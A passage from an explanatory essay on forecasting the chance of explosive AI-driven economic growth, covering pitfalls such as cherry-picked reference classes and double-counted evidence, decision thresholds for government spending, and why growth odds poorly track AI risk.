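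The survey's 1 percent seems to justify a modest reduction in the forecast, from 13 percent to about 10 percent. The economists surveyed know more than anyone else about how economies respond to new technology, which is the part of the example with the least evidence behind it. But the survey leaves out any progress in AI since February 2026. A plain average of the two figures, 7 percent, would also count the slow spread of electricity twice, because the precedent figure already includes it. Someone using the same method with different judgments could defend 4 percent or 20 percent.

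### Signs that the procedure is going wrong

Because the method leaves so much to judgment, a forecaster can use it to justify almost any answer. One sign of this is that the forecaster chose the reference class after the answer. The base rates in the table range from 0.3 to 17.5 percent, so anyone who already has a forecast in mind can find a row to support it. Writing down the classes and their weights before calculating anything makes this harder.

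A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice by accident. The forecaster in the example set a weight in 2022 and then updated it on later results. Someone who chooses a weight of 30 percent in December 2026 already knows those results, so multiplying the odds by 5.3 would count them twice. Updating again on new test scores would be the same mistake if the scores come from the same improvement in the same models.

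A third sign is that the forecaster would keep the same weight whatever happened, which means they aren't using it to forecast. To avoid this, they can say now how *w* would change in response to future growth. Suppose world output has a 50 percent chance of rising at least 5 percent above its previous peak in some year by 2033 if the argument is right, and a 10 percent chance if precedent holds. A weight of 31 percent should then rise to 69 percent if output grows that much, and fall to 20 percent if it doesn't.

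### From a probability to a decision

Growth of 15 percent probably won't happen if its chance is 10 percent, but it may still be worth preparing for. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a plan for taxes and benefits in an economy where AI does most of the work, and that the plan would avert $50 billion of harm if explosive growth came. The plan is worth the money if the chance is above 2 percent. All three forecasts from the mixture, 4.9, 12.7 and 24.4 percent, are above that threshold, so the government can decide without first settling *w*. If the plan cost $8 billion, the threshold would be 16 percent, and the decision would depend on *w*.

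The probability of explosive growth is also a poor guide to the danger from AI. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its risks forward. Raising output a great deal requires improving almost every link in the chain, while breaking one link can do great damage. Someone using AI to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory would need it to be superhuman only at software. A government could therefore accept the economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth and still have good reason to spend heavily on security.
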